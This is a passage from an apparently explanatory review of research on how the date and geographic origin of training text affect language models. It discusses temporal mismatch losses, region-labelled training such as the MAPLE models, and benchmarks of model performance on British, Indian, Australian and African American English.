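But new words probably explain only a small part of the outdated model's higher loss. The 287 words that Lazaridou and colleagues singled out made up about 0.7% of the test text, assuming test articles of average length. If the outdated model had predicted them as well as it predicted the average word, its loss would have fallen by about 0.015 bits per word, compared with a full gap to the control of 0.089 bits in the public news collection. Most of the gap must then have come from familiar words that writers had begun to use more often or in different contexts. This fits the finding that common nouns drove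 the overall trend.

Changes in the crawler could produce an asymmetry even if nobody's writing changed. Common Crawl reached many more sites from 2017 on, so later snapshots contain pages from both older and newer sites, while earlier snapshots cover far fewer kinds of site. Comparing only years on the same side of 2017 would help separate this effect from real changes in writing. The spread of machine-written text cannot be the main cause, because the asymmetry also appears in DCLM, which ends in 2022.

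Excess loss cancels differences in how hard the test texts are, but not differences in how good the models are. In the invented table, suppose that training on the 2023 text lowers the loss by 0.075 on every test, and that a mismatch in dates raises it by 0.125 in either direction. The excess loss would then be 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20 for the old model and 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05 for the new one, as in the table, and all of the asymmetry would come from the quality of the text. Averaging the two directions cancels the quality difference and leaves 0.125, so the evidence that a mismatch raises the loss is more secure than the evidence that it does so more in one direction.

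It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Quality scores stayed nearly constant in FineWeb and DCLM and fell in the C4 versions, a drop that should have worked against the asymmetry. But the benchmark averages that Yan and colleagues report rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 40.1 for 2017 and 41.8 for 2024. The rise could reflect slightly better training text, although the tests might also suit later text better.

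A newer model can be worse at predicting the wording of old pages and still contain more information about old events. Yan and colleagues used models to rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad news for a company's share price, and compared the ratings with the next day's return. When the model's training text ended the year before the headline, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The likely explanation is that the 2024 model's training text covered what happened next, though a generally better model would also have an advantage. The same comparison with a separate series of 4-billion-parameter models gave 0.296 and 0.327.

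### Model size

Longpre and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the date of their pretraining text, because models with 1.5 billion parameters lost an average of 0.41 points per year and those with 20 million lost 0.08. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the effect could grow, level off, or shrink above 1.5 billion parameters.

On the publisher task, the smaller model scored nearly as well as the larger one when the labelled data matched the test year, so weakness at the task does not explain why it lost only 0.02 points per year of mismatch between the pretraining data and the test data. It was also sensitive to the age of its labelled data, losing 2.36 points per year on average, close to the larger model's 2.84. Perhaps it retained too little detail from pretraining for the date of that text to matter after fine-tuning.

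Other comparisons of size do not show the same trend. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than their standard model, on outdated text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its performance worsened over time at a rate not significantly different from the standard model's. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on current text had lower perplexity. The two sizes are close together, so the result is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

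Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, tested a wider range of model sizes, using three sizes of Google's T5 with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell roughly linearly with each year of mismatch at every size. However, they varied the date only in fine-tuning, so the result does not contradict the finding about pretraining.

The effect of a date mismatch in these experiments also depends heavily on how it is measured. When Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on news from 2012 and tested it on news from 2013 to 2015, its perplexity was only 2% higher than that of models fine-tuned on the test years. When the task was to identify a politician's party, a mismatch of one to four years lowered scores by about 15 points. A small difference in average loss can therefore accompany a large difference on a particular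 task, so the excess losses that Thomas and colleagues measured cannot be converted directly into wrong answers.

Researchers have since trained somewhat larger models than those in the year-by-year web experiments, using text from restricted periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff before 1913. Neither covers recent web text, and TypewriterLM cannot be used to measure how performance changes from year to year because it has a single cutoff.

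### Snapshot dates and mixed years

The web experiments date text by when the crawler collected it. Longpre and colleagues counted the years mentioned in each version of C4 and found that the collection year was common, but mentions dropped off quickly for years about five or more earlier. Two snapshots taken three years apart therefore contain much text from the same period. This overlap makes the models more alike than if each were trained only on text written in its own year, so the measured loss per snapshot year probably understates the loss per year of writing. Changes in the crawler can instead raise the estimate.

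A model's performance depends on the calendar month of its training and test text as well as the number of years between them. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned 58 small models, each on one month of news from 2012 to 2016, and tested every model on every month. Each model did best on its own month, but also did relatively well on the same month in other years. Grouping snapshots by year averages out most of this seasonal pattern, but some of it remains if the crawls in different years fall in different months.

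The leading commercial models probably train on many years of text together, which *TiC-LM* describes as typical. This is the largest uncertainty in applying the single-year experiments to them. A model trained on many years can use a date or a recent name in the prompt to find the right period, while a model trained on a single old year has no newer text to use. The single-year experiments may therefore overstate the loss when the prompt clearly indicates the date.

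However, some evidence suggests that mixing years does not solve the problem. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on a narrow period and models trained on a wide range of dates both had weaknesses in recalling facts that change over time. Thomas and colleagues also compared models trained on all of FineWeb up to a given year with models trained on only the five years before it. The models trained only on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but neither mixture had a clear advantage on scientific papers from other fields.

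## Training experiments that vary the place of the text

Researchers have run far fewer controlled experiments on place than on time. Every Common Crawl page has a snapshot date, so a developer can easily sort a web corpus by year, but few pages state a country. Countries also have very different amounts of text, which makes it hard to train comparable Nigerian and American models. Most of the evidence comes from one project, MAPLE, which trained models on English news from different continents. Several earlier studies also trained separate models for separate places, but in each, something other than place could explain part of the result.

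### Earlier regional models

In *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces*, Dunn (2023) compared English from North America, Europe, Africa and South Asia. Each region's corpus had a billion words, half from web pages and half from tweets. Dunn trained word embeddings on each corpus and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 16,812 words. Embeddings from different regions shared only 19.7% to 26.8% of these neighbours. The North American and European embeddings shared no neighbours for "posh" or "daft", but 77% for "twelve".

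Dunn also trained each region's embeddings five times, shuffling the corpus each time. These repeated runs shared 71.5% to 74.1% of neighbours, so random variation in training cannot explain the gap between regions. But each region's runs used the same documents, and two separate billion-word samples of American English would probably also share less than 74%. Comparing one pair of regions with another avoids this problem, because the documents differ in every pair. North America and Europe shared 26.8% of neighbours and no other pair shared more than 22.0%, which suggests that place affects the embeddings.

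*Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter* (2021) describes eight small language models, each trained on one country's tweets. When filling the gap in "I like to drink ___ in the morning", the models for Argentina and Uruguay favoured mate, a herbal infusion, while those for Mexico and Spain favoured coffee. However, a larger foreign corpus can be more useful than a smaller local one. The Argentine model, which had about twice as much training text as the others, predicted missing words in Uruguayan and Colombian tweets better than those countries' own models did.

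*The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for Arabic. A close match between the varieties in the pretraining text and the task mattered more than the amount of text. The varieties were Modern Standard, dialectal and classical Arabic, which differ in formality and period as well as place.

In *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, Paul, Mandal and colleagues (2022) took two models trained on European and American legal text and continued their pretraining on Indian court judgments and statutes. Perplexity on Indian legal text fell from 7.13 to 5.25 for one model and from 11.18 to 8.78 for the other. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra training itself. The first model also got slightly better at labelling the parts of British Supreme Court judgments (F1 rose from 60.0 to 61.5). Separating the effect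 of the Indian text from that of the extra training would require a third model with the same amount of extra training on non-Indian law.

Image models provide a looser parallel. *No Filter* (2024) reports that models trained only on images with English captions did worse on four tests of culturally varied pictures than those trained on images with captions from around the world. The two sets of training data differ in language as well as place.

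### One continent at a time

In *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained every MAPLE model on the same amount of text. They used News on the Web, a corpus of English-language news that records each article's web address and country. They grouped countries by continent because some had too little text for a model of their own. "America" means the United States, Canada and Jamaica, and "Europe" means Britain and Ireland. The African group includes Nigeria and South Africa, and the Asian group includes India and the Philippines.

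Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model on 41.9 billion tokens from either one continent or all four. They trained one version on plain articles and another on the same articles with the web address, country and continent written in front. Such labels are a form of provenance metadata, information about a document's source. The single-continent models had 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and some of the four-continent models had 3 billion. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 held-out articles from each continent and calculated perplexity on the articles but not the labels.

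Every single-continent model had its lowest perplexity on articles from its own continent, at both sizes and with or without labels. The place of the training text must have made the difference, because if some continents' articles were just easier to predict, all four models would have done best on the same continent. The cause may not be dialect, since a model trained on British and Irish news also learns the names of ministers and football clubs, and the house styles of particular newspapers.

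The models trained on African articles did worse on other continents' articles than the other models did on African ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that African articles were shorter, concentrated more on a single theme and shared fewer names with articles from elsewhere. Repetition may also have contributed. The corpus had about 10 million American articles and 4 million African ones, so with equal token budgets the African model must have gone through each of its articles at least two and a half times as often as the American model did.

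This asymmetry is also less certain than the main result, because it compares perplexities on different test texts. If African news is easier to predict because it covers a narrower range of subjects, models trained on text from other continents will appear to do well on it. Measuring each model's excess loss relative to the test continent's own model would remove that difference in difficulty.

### Leaving a continent out

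Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters on text from three continents at a time, to test whether labels could make up for missing text. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity on that continent's articles and on a combined test set with 250 articles from each continent, whether or not the model had trained with labels. Labels could not make up for the missing text because they can only help a model select among regional patterns it has already learned.

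The increases were about the same size on both test sets, which is surprising because only a quarter of the combined set comes from the missing continent. If only that quarter were affected, the increase on the combined set should be much smaller. Part of the harm may therefore come from training on fewer distinct articles. A fair control would remove the same number of articles at random from all four continents.

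Leaving American news out of the training data usually did the least damage. To investigate, Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the 1,000 articles of the combined test set into four clusters, using the internal representations of the model trained without American news. They describe the continents as broadly mixed, but in one cluster 79% of the articles are American or European, and in another 80% are African or Asian. British and Irish news may therefore have partly substituted for the missing American news. That would also fit the difference between the users in Leeds and Lagos, since American text probably covers more of what the Leeds user needs.

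These experiments include a continent fully or not at all. If the four-continent models used articles in proportion to the number available from each continent, about 37% of their articles were American and 15% African. The results are good evidence that removing a share of that size does harm, but they don't show how much a model would change if the American share of a web corpus fell from, say, 60% to 50%.

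### Labels in a shared model

The mixture formula explains why a region label might help a model trained on text from several regions. The label identifies the region when the context doesn't, so the model can give nearly all the weight to that region's way of continuing the sentence.

*Freshman or Fresher?* (2015) built a similar idea into word embeddings. Its embedding of word w in region r is

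φ_r(w) = δ_MAIN(w) + δ_r(w)

The first term is shared by all regions, and the second is a regional adjustment that starts at zero. A word that people use in the same way everywhere can keep its shared embedding, so only words with regional differences need much regional text. The MAPLE models don't have this division built in, so they must learn from the labels which patterns are regional.

The four-continent models with labels had lower perplexity on every continent than those without. They came close to the labelled single-continent models, which often remained better on their own continent. The gap was smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion.

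Mukherjee and colleagues give exact perplexities for one pair of four-continent models with 1 billion parameters:

| Training text | Tested with labels | Tested without labels |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The difference between 9.97 and 9.33 combines the effects of training with labels and testing with them. When both models are tested with labels, training with them lowers perplexity from 9.85 to 9.33, a saving of about 0.08 bits per token. Regional spelling can account for very little of this, and local names and subjects probably matter much more. In the earlier example of a 75/25 mix of spellings, with one such choice in every 200 tokens, a label would save only 0.004 bits per token.

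The web address was the most effective single label, and models trained with it alone did at least as well as those trained with the address, country and continent together. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, such as .uk, but an address also identifies the newspaper and often includes words from the headline. Some of the reduction in perplexity could therefore come from information about the publisher or subject rather than the place. The result is still useful to developers, because a web crawl records every page's address, while the page's country is often unknown.

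Training with labels can also hurt a model's performance if the labels are missing later. When tested without labels, the model trained with them had a perplexity of 10.45, compared with 9.97 for the model trained without them. The single-continent models showed almost no such penalty, presumably because they did not need a label to identify the continent. Chatbot users seldom state a country, so a model trained with labels might serve them slightly worse unless the system added the label itself.

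Many articles already contain clues about where they come from. Mukherjee and colleagues took a model trained without labels and trained a simple classifier on its internal states at the end of the headline. The classifier identified the continent 67.5% of the time and the country 52.0%. With the address as a label, the figures were 91.5% and 89.5%. Labels should therefore help most with articles and questions that contain few clues about location.

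### One question, two right answers

To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues built LocalNewsQA, a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. The wording of 17,000 questions identifies the country. The other 1,700 don't specify a country, and each has a different correct answer in each of two countries. For example, one question asks which department is usually cited for census figures. The correct answer is the Department of Census and Statistics for Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner for India. Both are among the four options, so a model that always picks the Indian answer will be wrong for Sri Lanka.

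GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and an automatic process checked them against web sources. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 and accepted 96 by majority. All four rejected questions were among the 50 that left out the country, and they were rejected mostly because the right answer did not really differ between the two countries. Some of the accepted questions contain clues to the country. One about kindergarten mentions a province, which suggests Canada rather than the United States, the other country in the pair.

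The main measure is how often a model switches correctly between two countries' answers, favouring the answer for whichever country the prompt names. A model cannot switch when the prompt names no country, because the prompt is then the same for both countries. When the prompt did name the country, training on labels raised the rate of correct switching from 6.04% to 7.78% at 1 billion parameters and from 21.36% to 24.13% at 3 billion. Most of the switching therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, which worked even for models trained without labels.

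Those gains are about 30 and 47 more pairs out of 1,700. Each is roughly two standard errors if the models' results are treated as independent. Mukherjee and colleagues trained with a single fixed random seed, so the standard errors exclude variation between training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gain appeared at both sizes, but the effect could be considerably smaller or larger than measured.

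The rates are also low in absolute terms. Choosing between the two answers at random for each country would produce a correct switch 25% of the time and a wrong switch equally often. The models mostly kept the same preference whichever country the prompt named. The number of wrong switches matters too, because training on labels could raise the rate of correct switches just by making a model respond more to the country.

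Mukherjee and colleagues report larger accuracy gains on questions that leave out the country, of 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 at 3 billion. But these gains compare a model that had labels in both training and testing with one that had them in neither, so they include the benefit of naming the country in the prompt. That benefit alone was 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, an existing model outside the MAPLE project, but close to zero for Llama 3.2 1B. When the question's wording already determined the country, the MAPLE gains were only 0.9 and 2.1 points. This is consistent with the mixture formula, since the label adds little in that case.

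The test does not isolate the effect of the labels used in training, because the prompts also name the country in ordinary sentences, such as "This question is about Sri Lanka", which a model trained without labels can use. The prompts for the two model sizes also differ in wording, so the rise in switching from about 8% to 24% cannot be attributed to size alone. Even the larger models are small by current standards and trained only on news, where the country of publication is known and articles constantly mention local institutions. A much larger model trained on varied web pages might learn to use an ordinary mention of a country so well that labels in training add almost nothing.

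Post-training could also weaken the effect. After Mukherjee and colleagues tuned the labelled 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions, its rate of correct switching fell to about 14%. They had attached country labels to instructions that had nothing to do with those countries, which may have trained the model to rely less on the labels.

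## Tests of finished models: which English they write and understand

Most of the evidence on how finished models handle American and British English comes from Nayeem and Rafiei, who traced their 1,813 word pairs from tokenization to the models' written answers. Other researchers have tested how well models understand other varieties of English, including those spoken in Ireland and India.

### Tokenizers

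A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common words become single tokens and rare words stay in several pieces, so a word's token count is a clue to how common it was in the sample.

Nayeem and Rafiei used nine tokenizers to count the tokens in the American and British forms of each word pair. GPT-4o's tokenizer needed an average of 2.65 tokens for an American spelling and 2.77 for a British one, or 4.53% more. For vocabulary pairs, such as "flashlight" and "torch", the averages were 2.21 and 2.57, or 16.29% more. The vocabulary gap was between 12.66% and 18.72% in all nine tokenizers. Eight of them also needed more tokens for British spellings, while the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian model, showed no significant difference.

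Some of this gap comes from word length rather than the training text. British spellings are often longer ("colour", "traveller", "programme"), and longer words tend to need more tokens, but the reported percentages don't adjust for length. The vocabulary figures may have the same problem. The rule for sorting the pairs treated a difference in length as one sign of different words, so it may have put some longer British spellings in the vocabulary group.

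The extra tokens have very little direct effect on a British user. A 1,000-word text with five distinctively British spellings would need less than one extra token with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The averages also give rare words as much weight as common ones, and the listed words average more than two tokens each, which suggests that many of them are rare.

StableLM 2, a British-made model, evidently reuses the American vocabulary of GPT-4's tokenizer. It splits every American and British form on the list in the same places, and all 100,256 tokens that the two share have the same ID numbers. The developer's country is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles British English. Even the independently built Chinese, French and Emirati tokenizers in the comparison favoured American forms.

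### How likely a model finds each form

A word that takes two tokens is not necessarily less likely than a word that takes one. To measure whether models prefer American or British forms, Nayeem and Rafiei compared a model's loss on pairs of sentences that differ in a single form, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a base model and a post-trained model from each of five families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3.

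Their main comparison includes only sentence pairs with the same number of tokens, because they measured the average loss per token. Suppose the American sentence has five tokens and a total loss of 10 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. If the British form adds a sixth token and 1.4 bits, the total rises to 11.4 bits but the average falls to 1.9. The British sentence would look easier to predict, although the model gives it a lower probability. When both sentences have the same number of tokens, the one with the higher average loss is always less probable.

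All ten checkpoints gave the British sentences a higher loss, and the gap was larger after post-training in every model family. The average gap ranged from 0.189 per token for the Llama base model to 0.420 for the post-trained Falcon3. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a six-token British sentence would be about a third as likely as its American counterpart under the Llama base model and about a twelfth as likely under the post-trained Falcon3. A ratio of one third is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on a corpus like C4, where American spellings outnumber British ones by about three to one.

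Every checkpoint also gave the British version of every pair a lower probability. This is more surprising, because even a strongly American corpus should leave some exceptions. Many Americans write "aesthetic", for example, which the list counts as British. The researchers kept only what they call core-quality spelling pairs and also filtered by token count, which may have removed the exceptions. The result therefore describes a selected set of clear contrasts. The sentences also contain no clue to a place, so the test measures a model's starting preference, not what it would do halfway through a British newspaper article.

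### The English that chatbots write

Nayeem and Rafiei next asked ten models 300 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 300 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They left out any question that contained a word from their list, so that its spelling could not influence the answer. Each model answered every question twice, once "in English" and once "in British English (en-GB)", using about 50 words each time. They then used DiAlign, their method for classifying whole texts, to label each answer American or British. The table shows the percentage labelled American for seven of the models.

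| Model | Natural Questions, default | Natural Questions, British requested | ELI5, default | ELI5, British requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.00 | 45.33 | 77.00 | 34.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.00 | 51.00 | 75.33 | 42.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.67 | 42.33 | 73.33 | 37.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.67 | 47.33 | 69.00 | 30.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.67 | 41.67 | 73.33 | 40.47 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.67 | 66.00 | 66.00 | 63.33 |
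| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.00 | 69.67 | 73.33 | 67.00 |

Asking for British English had a large effect on the bigger models but little on the smallest ones. Each percentage is based on 300 answers and has a margin of error of about five points, so the default figures are too close to rank the models. StableLM 2 had much the same default as the American models, which is further evidence that the developer's country matters little.

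DiAlign classified 45.33% of GPT-4o's answers to the search questions as American English, even though the model was asked for British English. If DiAlign made errors at the same rates as it did on news passages, the true share would be between 41% and 48%, depending on which variety is harder to classify.

A greater concern is that a 50-word answer contains little evidence of which variety it is written in. If one word in 200 has a distinctively British form, 78% of such answers will have none. DiAlign then has to rely on small differences in how often ordinary phrases appear in American and British books, and these depend on the subject as well as the variety. An answer about baseball will contain phrases that are more common in American books even if a British person wrote it. The test lacks a comparison set of answers to the same questions by British writers. If DiAlign labelled 35% of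 those American, GPT-4o's 45.33% would be much weaker evidence that it failed to follow the instruction. The results also don't show how often a model writes "color" after a request for British English, which a British user would notice first.

The drop from 79.00% to 45.33% is more reliable than either figure, because the questions were the same both times. The request appeared to have less effect on longer answers. Among answers of up to 50 words, DiAlign's average score for American English was 68% by default and 47% when the prompt asked for British English. Among answers of more than 150 words, it was 61% in both cases. But the very long answers came mostly from small models that exceeded the word limit, and the request had little effect on StableLM 2, the wordiest of them, at any length. So the figures are weak evidence that a model drifts back to American English as it writes.

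These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading developers have since replaced them several times. Newer models generally follow instructions better, so they probably switch to British English more completely when a user asks for it, but what they write when nobody asks may not have changed. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) still describes modern models as understanding several varieties of English but answering in American English, though it cites a 2024 study to support this.

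Real users often reveal their variety of English in how they write, which the filtered questions did not allow. By the mixture formula, a question that contains "colour" or "at the weekend" should make a British answer more likely, but such cues may not be enough. A researcher behind a benchmark of English varieties writes, in an article published by the Australian research centre ADM+S, that models often "default" to American English even when the input is Irish or Indian English.

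### Whose tweets are easiest to predict

A model that writes American English by default can still understand other varieties well. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024), an early test of understanding, compared how well models predict English from different places. It used English tweets posted within 25 kilometres of 927 airports. Each sample contained 250 tweets, one for each of 250 common words such as "money" and "school", to keep the topics similar across samples. The 86,186 samples came from 130 countries.

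They measured each sample's perplexity with six models of up to 3 billion parameters from Meta's OPT series and the international BLOOM project. Both series were released in 2022. The table gives average scores for the largest model in each series, in standard deviations from the worldwide mean. A negative score means the tweets were easier to predict than average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
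|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The models predicted British tweets almost as well as American ones, but did worse on Nigerian and especially Indian tweets. The pattern was much the same across model sizes and both series, except in the smallest BLOOM model. It was also stable over time. When Dunn and colleagues split the samples from 153 well-covered places into two periods, about 97% of the places showed no significant difference between the periods.

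The amount of web text from each country can't explain this order by itself. *AboutMe* located slightly more Indian than Canadian websites, yet Canadian tweets were far easier to predict. Canadian writers may benefit from their similarity to American ones. Spelling is not the main factor either, since most writers in the Philippines use American spellings and their tweets were among the hardest to predict. Dunn and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how predictable a country's tweets were and its population, GDP per person or amount of international air travel.

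Much of the difference could come from the tweets themselves. A tweet that switches into Hindi or Tagalog, or names a local politician, may be hard to predict for reasons other than its English. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity can't separate unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary from unfamiliar places and people. They also had no model trained on Indian tweets, so they could not calculate excess loss, which would correct for differences in how predictable the tweets are. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were small and lacked the post-training that chatbots receive.

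### Exam questions rewritten in other varieties

Benchmarks offer a more practical measure of understanding, because researchers can ask the same question in two varieties of English and see whether the model still answers correctly. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this with three question sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google users), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions in six varieties by applying grammatical rules. One rule drops the verb "is", which turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying". The answer options stayed in standard American English.

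When MMLU questions that a model had first answered correctly in standard American English were rewritten in Indian English, accuracy on them fell by 8.8 to 18.7 percentage points. Accuracy changed much less across all the rewritten questions.

| Model | Accuracy, standard American English | Change in Indian English, all rewritten questions | Change in Indian English, questions first answered correctly |
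|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | +0.6 | −18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | −1.9 | −8.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | −2.7 | −9.2 |

The last column can only contain zeros and losses. A model starts with 100% on those questions, so any change in its answers lowers the score. The full change in accuracy depends on movement in both directions:

change = (1 − a) × g − a × l

Here a is the accuracy on the original questions, l is the share of right answers that become wrong, and g is the share of wrong answers that become right. The last column measures only l. For Gemma 2B, a is 0.341 and l is 0.187, so the model lost about 6.4 points. Its overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points, so it must have gained about 7 points on questions it had first answered wrongly.

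These gains do not mean that Gemma understood Indian English better. MMLU has four options per question, so 34.1% is not far above chance, and many of its answers were probably guesses that a small change of wording could alter. A model that understood neither variety and guessed afresh each time would score 25% in both. On the questions it first got right, its score would appear to fall from 100% to 25%.

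Pan and colleagues focus on the questions the model first answered correctly, because these show that it had the knowledge to answer. They also report results for all questions, which better estimate what a user would experience. Across all questions, GPT-4o mini's scores were modestly lower in Indian English, by 2.7 points on MMLU, 2.3 on BoolQ and 1.2 on SciQ. To attribute either set of losses to Indian English, they would need to compare them with the losses from an equally large rewording in standard English.

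### How natural the rewritten text is

The rules can also produce text that few people would write. Multi-VALUE takes its features from a database of spontaneous speech, while exam questions and requests to chatbots are written. It also applies uncommon features more often than speakers use them, to test models harder. An Indian student who says "She always studying" to a friend might well use standard English with a chatbot. *VALUE* (2022), which presents an earlier project of the same kind, describes its rewritten text as a stress test and warns that synthetic text doesn't capture how speakers vary their use of dialect with the situation. However, *Multi-VALUE* (2022) reports that results on its rewritten text predict results on text that people have translated into a dialect.

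Unnatural text does not necessarily exaggerate the problem. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. They scored every problem, so their results don't have the selection effect. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the standard versions and 52.9% of the rewritten ones. The losses were smaller when they converted the standard versions by rule instead. The speakers had used phrases that the rules lacked, such as "wrap it up" for encoding an answer.

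Lin and colleagues also added typing errors to the standard problems until they were as hard for a model to predict as the dialect versions. The two larger models compared, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, did better on the misspelled problems than on the dialect versions, which is good evidence that the losses were not just a reaction to unusual text. But the size of the loss depended heavily on the task and the prompt. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and the 240 planning problems account for about four fifths of that fall. Prompting it to think step by step cut the overall loss from 11.6 points to 4.3. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, lost 2.6 points.

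African American English is a variety within the United States, so these results do not measure what happens to users in other countries. The speakers also wrote in dialect because the researchers asked them to, and may use less of it when typing to a chatbot. The human rewriting is still the better guide to what such text looks like.

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used language models to do the rewriting. One model followed step-by-step guidelines for each grammatical feature, and a second checked that the meaning had not changed. The researchers rewrote six benchmarks in 18 dialects, including Irish, Welsh, Australian and several kinds of English from England, but not Indian or Nigerian English. They also rewrote them in 20 kinds of learner English, defined by the writer's first language and level. They then tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, without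 selecting questions by whether the model had first answered correctly.

Scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on knowledge questions and 4.7 on reasoning questions when the questions were in dialect. The drops were smaller for the English of southeast England. With questions in that variety, GPT-4o mini scored 75.7% on MMLU, compared with 76.3% on the original, and 92.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 93.0%.

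Nearly all of the extra loss on reasoning comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, where the models lost an average of 10.9 points. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two possible words to fill it, and a single detail usually determines the answer. If a rewrite drops or changes that detail, nobody can answer the question. The average loss on the other two reasoning benchmarks was 1.3 points, the same as for knowledge. Without one odd result, in which o4-mini gained 6.6 points, it was about 2 points.

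The average losses were much larger for learner English, at 10.9 points for knowledge and 22.6 for reasoning, but these results also suggest that the rewriting damaged some questions. On WinoGrande, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6% with the most basic learner English. A model would get 50% by guessing, so difficulty in understanding the English would only bring a score down towards 50%. Either the rewriting changed which answer was right, or the scoring missed some of the models' answers.

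Lee and colleagues checked a sample of the rewrites by hand. The checking model had a precision of 83.6%, which implies that about one in six of the rewrites it accepted had changed the meaning. Errors at that rate could account for much of the small average loss for dialects. They could also partly explain the finding that models did worse on dialects further from American English, because those dialects needed more changes and each change could introduce an error.

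### Reviews and comments by real speakers

Text that people wrote for their own purposes avoids these problems. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and Britain, along with comments from Reddit forums about each country. They left out tourist attractions to reduce the number of reviews by visitors. Native speakers labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The researchers then fine-tuned nine models on labelled examples from one country at a time and tested them on other examples from the same country. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the nine models.

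| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The models did worst on Indian English in all three tasks. Unreliable labels are an unlikely cause. When a second annotator labelled 50 texts from each country, agreement on sentiment was slightly higher for the Indian texts than for the Australian ones. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap was widest on Google reviews, which had more Indian than Australian examples.

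The large gap on Google reviews is hard to attribute to dialect, however. The Indian reviews were almost entirely in English, while the Indian Reddit comments often mixed in other languages. If dialect were the main difficulty, the models should have done worse on the comments, but they did better. Failed training runs may have lowered some averages. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest of the nine models, averaged only 0.45 on the reviews. A model that labelled every review positive would score 0.43, since about three quarters of them were positive. The smaller gap on Reddit comments probably better reflects the difference between varieties.

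Natural text also lacks the matched questions of the other benchmarks. Indian commenters wrote about different subjects, and their comments averaged 27 words, compared with 38 for the British and 52 for the Australian ones. Tone is harder to judge in a short comment. The labels for variety are also uncertain. When an Indian and a British annotator tried to identify the variety of 300 texts, their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most often on Indian English and had trouble telling Australian from British.

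To look for causes, Srirag and colleagues examined texts that Mistral Small, the best of the nine models, had misclassified. They counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts, but only 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. This fits the idea that Indian grammar and vocabulary caused the errors. But they didn't count the features in texts that the model classified correctly, and dialect features may be just as common in the Indian texts among those.

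Sarcasm was difficult to detect in every variety. Mistral Small could learn to judge sentiment from one country's texts and apply it to another's with little loss, but training it to detect sarcasm in one country made it worse at detecting sarcasm in the others. Three smaller models that Painter and colleagues tested before adapting them, including Qwen3 8B, scored 85% to 87% for sentiment but 34% to 38% for sarcasm across the three varieties together. Recognising sarcasm often requires knowing what a commenter is referring to, such as a politician's broken promise or a city's unreliable trains, so a model that lacks these local facts can miss the sarcasm even when it understands every word.

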